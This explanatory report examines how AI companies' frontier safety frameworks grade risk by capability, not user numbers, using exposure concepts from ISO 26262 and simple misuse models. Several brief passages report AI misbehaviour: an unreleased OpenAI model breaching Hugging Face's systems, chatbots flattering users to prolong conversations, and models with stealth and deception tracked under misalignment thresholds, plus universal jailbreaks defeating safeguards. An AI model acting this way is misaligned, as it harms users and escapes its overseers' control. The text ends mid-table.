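| Biological or chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
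| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |
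| Manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | None |
| Misaligned models | Research categories without thresholds | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | People rely on the model heavily, and it has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomy and deception |

Three cells in the table depend on more than what a model can do in a test. Google's level for AI research, for example, requires that the company has actually used the model to speed up AI development.

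Anthropic's threshold for AI research can likewise depend on an observed result, a doubling in the pace of progress. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold increase in a year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold increase, as much as two normal years. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the overall pace must double, so the threshold would not apply if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much.

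Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models comes closest to counting exposure. It covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it appears in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". A model could be below the threshold as a writing aid and cross it when a company lets it run the training of its successors. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later perhaps in governments. Like exposure in ISO 26262, the threshold concerns the situations the model is in. It doesn't require a count of users, so a model with a few hundred users could qualify if they relied on it heavily and gave it enough access to sensitive assets.

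### How the criteria leave out scattered harm

OpenAI adds an area to the tracked part of the Preparedness Framework only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of ability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could amount to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
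4. Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The hypothetical model described earlier, which had a billion users and gave 10,000 dangerously wrong answers a year about matters such as medicine doses, would probably fail this test, though it would meet some of the criteria. The path to harm is plausible, and a developer could measure the model's accuracy on questions about doses. If 3,000 of the answers caused grave injury, the harm would also count as severe, since OpenAI does not specify that the thousands of victims must come from one event.

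A risk must meet all five criteria, and this one probably fails the last two. People took wrong doses on the advice of websites and relatives long before 2021, so the harm is hardly net new, although someone could argue that no single source had ever given so much bad advice. Each patient feels the harm at once, but the thousands of injuries build up over a year, and the company could correct the model in March.

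Such a filter makes sense because a company has time to notice a harm that builds up slowly and fix the model, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. It is reasonable to use the most demanding pre-release checks for irreversible dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. But this reasoning depends on someone counting the slow harms, and 3,000 injuries among a billion users could easily be mistaken for unrelated accidents.

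OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a much lower figure. Its systemic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The company wrote the document to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

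Even with the threshold lowered from thousands to 50, the condition of a single incident tends to leave out everyday harm. Each wrong dose is a separate incident with one victim, so the model could injure 3,000 people a year, or 300,000, without coming near 50 deaths in any one incident. However, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk "includes" incidents on that scale and is not limited to them.

HSE's limit on societal risk also uses the number 50, but attaches a probability to it, whereas OpenAI requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Neither rule limits the total harm from many small accidents.

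The other companies also set high thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Google's tracked levels come closest to a lower threshold, but there are only two, so a significant harm can fall outside both.

### Why persuasion lost its tier

Persuasion is the clearest case of a danger that these filters removed. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had tiers for it. A model would have been Critical if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 version dropped persuasion entirely and did not move it to the research categories, where OpenAI places dangers it is still studying.

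OpenAI's two reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where content came from, and that the risks do not fit the framework's criteria, including its definition of severe harm. The company still prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates covert influence campaigns, and studies how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

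The blogger thezvi rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought this did not excuse the company, especially given how extreme the old Critical threshold was. He also asked OpenAI's own model o3, whose answer was to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

His objection is strong against the second reason. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could cause severe harm by any definition, including harm to thousands of people at once. The removal makes more sense for weaker persuasion, where each conversation has a small effect and the harm adds up across many conversations.

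In its May 2026 document, OpenAI brought back manipulation as one of four kinds of systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It sets three for each of the other risks, though most of the tiers for loss of control are provisional. The company considers its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may address many of the risks, such as influence campaigns, better than testing before release.

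Google DeepMind introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Axios reported that the company had also developed new tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). So at least one developer thinks it can usefully measure manipulation before release.

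The companies may be partly thinking of different harms. Google's level requires a model that can change a person's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" over its conversations with them. A laboratory study can detect an effect of that size. An influence campaign may need only a slight effect on each person if it reaches enough people. If a model changed the vote of one user in 1,000, a study with 500 participants would probably not detect the effect, but if 100 million voters used the model, it would change 100,000 votes. Google's level would not obviously cover such a model, and a company that relied on monitoring would discover the effect only after release.

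### Where the scale of use does count

Before releasing a model that has reached one of its levels for misuse, Google estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. It may consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, as well as the scope of the deployment. Google notes that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones, so a model with a billion users could need stronger safeguards than an identical model with a thousand.

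But if both models are below every level, Google deems the risk of releasing each one acceptable, on the grounds that they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The framework thus takes the scale of use into account for the most capable models, but not for models below every level.

OpenAI's frameworks are similar. If a model scores below preset thresholds on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. For riskier models, OpenAI considers the "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, and the scale and probability of harm when judging the residual risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can give only trusted customers access, or release a model to gradually wider groups while watching for abuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns protection against misuse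 and misalignment "at scale" to the external deployment stage.

Scale has also affected Anthropic's reasoning about weapons. In May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its scenarios for biological and similar weapons involved large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, which works for anyone who learns it, more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees who might be capable of it. Anthropic thus treats the number of people with access as part of the risk even when the harm is catastrophic. Experts disagree about whether it should be treated this way.

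The current policy is less clear about whether the risk is per user or across all users. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". A tiny increase in each user's likelihood of causing such harm would be acceptable on the per-user reading, even with a billion users, but might not be if the policy refers to all users together.

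A model's use can also grow after its release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a significant change in deployment conditions can trigger a new assessment of an existing model if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting customers retrain the model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work) and adding significant new features. These are only examples, so growth from a million users to a billion could in principle count too, but OpenAI does not mention it.

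The newer framework goes a little further. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model's use, or the way OpenAI has built it into other systems, has materially increased the risk. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but sees no need to if a model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update. This regular check might therefore lead to no new report for a model that had only become more popular.

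In other places, "scale" refers to use inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before the "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber abilities. Flynn and colleagues extended Google's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced AI research levels. The 2026 version of Google's framework uses the term "high-risk" internal deployments, which Google defines by purpose, such as building security systems or automating AI research. The condition now depends less on the amount of use and more on the kind of use, as in exposure classes.

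Internal scale matters because a few thousand employees can use a model very heavily when AI agents work for them all day. Every action by an agent with access to sensitive systems is a chance for something to go wrong, whether or not the public can use the model. The computing power needed for monitoring also rises with use. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring and estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

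Anthropic's Risk Reports have the broadest scope. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models, including those below the thresholds, and certain internal ones. Each report has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It could show how the risk grows as more people use the models. But it covers catastrophic risks, so wrong doses would not appear even if they were the models' most common serious failure.

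### Why the companies grade by capability

The companies base their tiers on capabilities mainly for a practical reason that the Frontier Model Forum gives. Before release, a developer can test for an ability but can hardly quantify the risk. OpenAI built the same idea into its criteria, since it tracks an area only if it can build or adopt tests for the relevant abilities.

Capability is also hard to measure. It is easier to measure than risk, but the difference is smaller than the tiers suggest. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower limit on a model's capability, because people may later find better ways to draw it out. When the results are unclear, the company can treat a threshold as crossed because it cannot rule that out, as it first did with Astra. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research twice since the February 2026 rewrite and admits that the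 threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

The difficulty of measurement explains why the companies do not calculate the full risk, but it does not explain why they leave out the number of users. A company that serves a model on its own computers knows how many accounts use it and how many requests they make, probably more precisely than it knows how well the model can help with weapons. It cannot know in advance how many users a new model will have, but it can make a fair guess if the model will replace one that already has hundreds of millions. The harder things to measure are how often those users get into risky situations and how often the model then fails.

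A better reason to base tiers on ability is that a company may lose control of how many people have its model. Google points out that the release or theft of a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards and gain access to any critical abilities. The developer's user count is then a poor measure of how many people have the model. A theft would make a tier based on 1,000 approved customers out of date, but a tier based on ability would still be right.

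The breach at Hugging Face supports the companies' method as well. The model responsible had no public users, so grading based only on the number of users would have put it in the lowest class. Any scheme that added deployment scale would still have to let capability alone justify strict safeguards, and scale could raise a model's grade but not lower it.

### Harms outside the tiers

A company can still have rules and staff for a harm that has no tier. OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms less severe than those in its framework. It handles persuasion partly through its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy, which limits what customers may do, and to its research on how AI affects society. Google describes its framework as part of a larger set of safety practices, and the other practices can require stricter safeguards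 than a model's tier does.

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI has to write a report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group has to review the report, and the release has to wait until the safeguards are sufficient. Anyone can read the threshold and ask whether the company has kept to it. The frameworks contain no such threshold for harms outside the tiers, so outsiders have much less to check the company against.

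Usage policies also work better against deliberate misuse than against harm from wrong answers. They give a company grounds to ban a customer who runs a network of fake accounts, but a parent who asks about the dose of a child's medicine and gets a wrong answer has broken no rule. For such cases the company has to rely on the model's training, on warnings in the product and on what it learns from complaints and monitoring. None of the three companies' frameworks sets a rate or yearly number of wrong answers at which the company would hold back a model.

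## Whether exposure matters for catastrophic misuse

The number of users clearly matters for failures whose harm adds up across users, such as wrong doses, but it may matter less for weapons. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen that kills a million people, it makes little difference whether the model had a thousand users or a billion. This is much of the argument for leaving user numbers out of the tiers.

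### The case for grading by capability alone

A single malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and someone who wants to build a weapon will pick the model most likely to help. If a specialist model with 5,000 users were better at biology than a chatbot with 500 million, it could attract more would-be attackers.

The number of people who have a dangerous tool can also change suddenly. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. A low grade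 given in March 2017 because few people had the exploits would have been useless by May.

Nobody could take the exploits back, and the same is true of a model's weights once people have copied them.

A capability tier can therefore be understood as a risk grade with exposure always set to the maximum. A car engineer who didn't know where people would drive a car could do the same by choosing E4, the highest exposure class, for every situation. Some grades would then be too strict, which would cost money. For AI, the consequences of grading too strictly and too leniently are even more unequal. Strict safeguards on a dangerous model with few users waste some effort, whereas weak safeguards could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe.

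Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also favour capability thresholds for most decisions, mainly because risk is hard to estimate. They add that companies would have an incentive to underestimate it. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

### A simple model of misuse

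Whether user numbers really drop out depends on how many of the users are malicious and how often they succeed. A rough calculation needs only four quantities:

expected catastrophes = users × malicious share × attempts each × chance of success per attempt

If the attempts are independent and each is unlikely to succeed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−expected catastrophes)

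Suppose a model has a billion users and one in a million is malicious. Each malicious user makes one attempt a year to cause a catastrophe, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. (These numbers are invented.) That makes 1,000 attempts and one expected catastrophe a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63%, because the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With ten million users, there are only ten attempts a year and the chance is about 1%.

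On these assumptions, the number of users matters a great deal even though a single malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, because most attempts fail and a model with more users is used in more attempts.

However, the calculation assumes that malicious users are a fixed share of all users. If they seek out the model, as defenders of capability tiers expect, a smaller user base won't contain proportionally fewer of them. The table starts with 1,000 malicious users among a billion users and varies only how much that number falls as the user base shrinks.

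| How the number of malicious users changes | Malicious users among ten million | Chance of catastrophe with ten million users | Chance with a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all users | 10 | 1% | 63% |
| With the square root of all users | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| Half seek out the model anyway, half are in proportion | 505 | 40% | 63% |
| All seek out the model anyway | 1,000 | 63% | 63% |

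The last row is the clearest case for ignoring user numbers. It applies to people who already have a plan and are looking for a model to help with it. The first row applies to people who would never have looked for such a model but try something because it is already on their phone.

A little evidence suggests that some attempts happen only because a model is available. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared people with and without AI access and found that the model helped novices most with the first questions in a chain of attack steps. RAND suggests that the model gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the motivation effect is real, wider access creates some attackers as well as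 equipping existing ones. That would rule out the last row, though the true answer could still be close to it.

The number of users affects the probability of catastrophe most when attempts rarely succeed, so the choice of row matters less for a very capable model. If half of all attempts succeeded, the probability that ten malicious users would cause at least one catastrophe would be 99.9%, and a hundred times as many users would barely raise it. Only limiting access to a tiny group of trusted users would lower it much, and only for as long as nobody else got the model.

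Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model's instructions work at all. If they do, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and if they don't, every attempt fails. The average success rate is still one in 1,000, so a billion users still produce one expected catastrophe. But the chance of at least one is now about 10% instead of 63%, because catastrophes happen only if the instructions work. Adding another billion users would barely change it. When there are already many attempts and their outcomes are correlated in this way, adding users can raise the chance of a catastrophe by less than the simple formula implies.

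### Counting attackers instead of users

Published risk models contain similar terms, but for the number of attackers in the world rather than the number of users of a particular model. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort possible makers of destructive worms into five classes. They roughly estimate that there are a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 organised groups, 10 to 50 leading cyber states such as North Korea and Iran, and about five top states such as the US and China.

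For each class, they multiply the probability that its members could launch a worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to. This gives pᵢ, the chance of an attack from class i in a year. The chance of an attack from any class is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all five classes together. The logic is the same as in the simple model: work out the chance that nobody attacks and subtract it from 1.

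The number of people in a class affects the result only through willingness, since a larger class is more likely to contain someone willing. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better. They also assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, so the model cannot show what happens if only some hobbyists get access to a powerful AI system.

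In one survey, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They then estimated it for a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write the necessary exploits within three months. The median expert's estimate rose to 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%. Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in that round, but both groups thought the ability would make a large difference.

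Respondents explained the increase partly by the large number of moderately skilled hackers and their lack of restraint compared with top states. This complicates the choice between capability and exposure, because capability partly determines how many users count. If only five states can carry out an attack, it hardly matters that a million hobbyists would like to. A more capable model can turn thousands of people who want to do harm but lack the skill into real threats.

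The survey question also assumed maximum exposure, with openly downloadable weights and no safeguards. The median respondent in each group thought that keeping the weights private and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly from less skilled attackers, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Halstead and Righetti say it is difficult to rule out that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would meet their condition if released openly without safeguards.

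A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that multiplying actors, attempts, success rates and impact was "much less informative than asking experts directly". Halstead and Righetti did both, which is sensible when every term is uncertain. But a direct estimate of total risk doesn't show how the risk would change if a model had ten times as many users, unless experts are asked specifically about that. So far, these surveys haven't included that question.

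### How harmless users can raise the risk

A larger user base can make misuse more likely even if it contains no extra malicious users. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how, although the number of users doesn't appear in their formula. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs estimates the yearly harm from misuse as

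R = a × D × p

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and p is the average chance of success. An attempt counts only if a novice with less than $30,000 works on it for more than two weeks. The chance of success rises with the time an attacker puts in, so p is an average over the amounts of time different attackers are willing to put in.

Safeguards work in this model by slowing attackers down. A hired team of testers tries to get round them, and the developer uses the results to estimate how much longer a real attacker would need. If the delay is long enough, some attackers give up before they succeed. The developer then compares the remaining risk with the risk in a world without the AI model, and releases it only if the difference is below a set limit.

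Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, so a is the same for a billion users as for a thousand, as in the last row of the table. But they note that, after release, a much larger pool of people can look for holes in the safeguards. If someone who means no harm finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, an attacker can use it the same day.

A larger user base can raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, without changing a, the number of attackers. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers who will all find the model however popular it is, and each makes one attempt a year. While the safeguards hold, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. If a jailbreak raises the success rate to one in 1,000, the annual chance rises to 63%. Some hobbyist is much more likely to find that jailbreak if the model has a billion users than if it has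 a thousand.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing safeguards after release and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. A month would be soon enough in that case, but not if the jailbreak allowed someone to do great harm within days. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic given how much easier the jailbreak makes an attack.

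### Crime that grows with the number of attempts

For fraud and extortion, the useful measure is the total loss, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success is practically 100% every year, so it doesn't help in grading risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by top states. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. For each kind of attack, the paper multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars, with and without AI.

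Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses shows how uncertain such inputs are. Criminals don't publish figures for failed attempts, so the researchers estimated the number of attempts by a ten-person gang in three ways. They got 150 a year based on the gang's resources, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the gang motivated. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

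They assumed about 200 such gangs, which together make 40,000 attempts a year. About 10% succeed technically, and about 30% of those lead to a payment, so victims pay roughly 1,200 ransoms. These gangs seek $100,000 on average, so the ransoms would total $120 million a year, before counting what victims spend on repairs. If AI doubled both the number of gangs and the attempts each gang makes, the total would rise to $480 million, even if no single attack were any worse.

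The best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest increase was for phishing, where a lone amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 tries to redirect a company's payments. Phishing and data theft also had the largest increases in the number of attacks. The estimated risk was much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two cybersecurity tests. Models have improved so much since autumn 2025 that the estimates for the hypothetical model are probably the better guide to current risk.

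No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios. AI helped criminals carry out more attacks and better ones, though attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of change. A company can learn something about the quality of attacks from a capability test, but their number also depends on how many criminals have the model and how cheaply they can run it.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against smaller businesses, but language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk. The researchers also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access,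 which would be a natural place to account for how a company releases its model.

Crime would not be proportional to one model's user numbers, because a fraudster who can't use one chatbot may switch to another that is nearly as good. If a model doubles its users by taking them from a similar competitor, the total amount of fraud may not change. Deployment scale matters more when a new model gives many criminals an ability they didn't have.

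High-volume crime can also occasionally cause a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues think rare, extreme attacks account for a substantial part of the expected damage, and that their method may not capture such attacks well. Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought less skilled hackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, through poorly targeted attacks. If one ransomware attempt in a million accidentally caused such damage (another invented number), 40,000 attempts a year would give a 4% annual chance of disaster, and 400,000 would give 33%.

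### When exposure drops out of the grade

A company can account for exposure when it sets a capability threshold, and then leave it out of the grade. Suppose that each year it accepts at most a 1% chance of catastrophe and expects at most 1,000 attempts, however popular its model becomes. Each attempt must then have less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A threshold set at the abilities that would raise the chance above that already accounts for the maximum number of attempts, so the company doesn't need to count users again. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds this way, and it is the best version of the capability-only approach.

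None of the thresholds described in the previous section comes with an assumed number of attempts, so outsiders can't check how much exposure it allows for. This matters most for models just below a threshold. They may get none of the strict safeguards applied to models just above it, which are treated as if every attacker in the world had access. Yet a model with half the success rate produces the same expected number of catastrophes if attackers make twice as many attempts. Assuming maximum exposure is therefore cautious only if the company also assumed it when choosing the threshold.

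For a model far above the threshold, a small number of users should not lower the grade. The number of users still affects which safeguards the model needs, because more users will find more weaknesses in them. For fraud and similar crime, exposure always counts toward the grade, since the losses add up and there is no single event to prevent.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a focus on capabilities leaves out large-scale harms to society. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses linked to particular capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination, which build up as organisations adopt AI in important areas. Their objection is persuasive for those harms, but it barely weakens the case for strict safeguards on a model that could help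 one person build a weapon.

The biggest unknown is which row of the table is closest to the truth, and companies could start to find out from their own records. Anthropic analysed 13,873 actions by people who misused its models for cyberattacks and gave each person or group a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on how threatening they seemed and how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for. If a company kept such records while its user base grew tenfold, it could check whether the number of high-scoring attackers also grew tenfold. It would miss undetected attackers, who may include the most dangerous ones.

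## Measuring how often risky situations arise when people use AI models

The earlier example of dangerous medicine doses assumed that each user asks one risky question a year. For a real model, someone has to measure that rate. An AI company can in some ways do this more easily than a carmaker, because its customers' conversations pass through its own computers, while a carmaker has to rely on statistics about how people drive. But the company first has to decide what to count, which is hard for a model with no fixed purpose.

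Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that the risk assessment in ISO 26262 does not suit self-driving cars. Three of their objections concern exposure and apply to chatbots too: nobody can list every situation a car might face, the car's own decisions affect which ones it gets into, and how often they occur varies with place and time.

### Situations that nobody can list

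People expect a self-driving car to take them safely from one place to another. Even for this one task, Warg and colleagues consider the number of relevant situations virtually infinite unless the makers restrict where and when the car may drive. A general-purpose model has no single task that people expect it to do.

The closest thing to a list of uses comes from looking at what people have already done with AI models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and ran on a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot site. The system groups similar conversations and describes each group, so analysts don't need to write the categories in advance. It found thousands of groups, including requests for help with interpreting dreams or improving traffic flow, and requests for the model to act as Dungeon Master in a fantasy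 game.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, can miss the rare dangers that risk assessment most needs to find. To protect privacy, it discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If one conversation in 100,000 involved some new danger, a sample of a million would contain about ten of them, too few to appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, say it is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's safety staff run it without the size limit, so the company may know of dangers that never appear in its published figures.

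An analyst could also make every category on the list look rare by dividing it into narrower ones, as an engineer could with driving on wet roads. Warg and colleagues avoid this problem by setting limits on how often each kind of harm may occur, which doesn't require a list of situations.

### When a model affects its own exposure

Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. If a person is driving, engineers can use traffic statistics to estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than that. But if developers design a self-driving car to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will seldom need more than 4. Exposure then depends on the design, and Warg and colleagues warn that engineers risk circular reasoning if they treat exposure as fixed when assessing that same design.

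A chatbot's replies can increase its exposure to risky situations. For example, if a user vaguely suspects that their neighbours are watching them and the chatbot flatters them by agreeing, they have a reason to return with more evidence, and each further message is another chance to do harm. The conversation might have ended after two messages if the chatbot had suggested more ordinary explanations.

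If the user continues after each reply with probability p, the average number of messages they send is

1 / (1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model keeps the user talking after 80% of its replies and a more flattering model does so after 95%. The first would receive five messages per conversation on average, and the second 20. The flattering model would have four times the exposure, counted in messages, even if the same people came to it with the same worries.

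*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this pattern. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could disempower people, meaning give them false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. The danger of false belief usually came from the model emphatically agreeing with something the user already thought, and seldom from the model making things up. This danger usually grew as the conversations went on.

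It mostly stayed level when users wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages to send to a partner, so the feedback seems stronger for some hazards than for others. The study also can't show that agreement made the conversations longer, because people with elaborate theories may have more to write.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, so training a model to earn such ratings might make it more flattering. Developers use preference models in training to predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering answers. Using it to choose answers did not much change how many were disempowering.

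More exposure is not always bad. A suicidal person who keeps talking to a model that responds well sends more messages about suicide, but those conversations may make them safer.

Exposure to risk from AI agents, which act through software tools, depends partly on how much users trust them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. But an interruption can come after the agent has deleted the wrong file. An agent can also reduce exposure by asking before it acts. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex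 tasks as on the simplest.

An exposure figure measured with one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. A company could partly solve this by classifying the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model has replied, and separately counting the conversations that become risky later. Even first messages may depend on the model, though, because a user it has flattered for months may open a new conversation differently.

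### Differences between products and over time

Snow on the road depends on the season, and pedestrians cross some streets more often than others. Warg and colleagues think using a single exposure figure for all times and places can make a design too cautious. For chatbots, a single figure could also make the design too lax.

Usage differs widely between products. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. On ChatGPT, only 4.2% of messages in a 2025 study concerned programming, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second a share of messages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

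Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1% of conversations about software, about 5% of those about health and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The mix of topics can therefore change the overall rate substantially. In their sample from Claude.ai, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. If none of those were about software, the rate among conversations about other topics was about 0.13%. A chatbot that behaved the same way would then have an overall rate of about 0.12% if only 4% of its conversations were about software, some 60% higher than the rate on Claude.ai.

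The mix of uses changes quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%, a change that United Nations University says took about a year. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of messages over the study period. The mix also varies by language. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese discussed care for the elderly more often than usual, so a company that sampled only English would underestimate its exposure to questions about old people's health.

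The share of risky conversations in a sample can rise even when the risk does not. Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but they could not determine the cause. One possibility is that better models made fewer basic mistakes, so users sent fewer ratings about those, and troubling conversations became a larger share of the rated ones.

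Regular measurement would address much of this, and it need not cost much. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

### Users, conversations, messages, hours and actions

ISO 26262 lets engineers measure exposure by time or by frequency. Exposure to AI hazards has at least five possible units, and the same hazards can rank differently depending on which unit is used.

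This example, again with invented numbers, covers 1,000 users over a 30-day month. A hundred of them each ask one question about a medicine dose, which takes two minutes. Five depend on the model for everyday decisions, and each spends an hour a day in a single conversation, sending 40 messages. Twenty use an agent that can delete their files. Each of them gives it ten tasks, with one message per task, and a task takes 15 minutes and 200 actions.

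| Unit | Questions about doses | Dependent conversations | Agent that can delete files |
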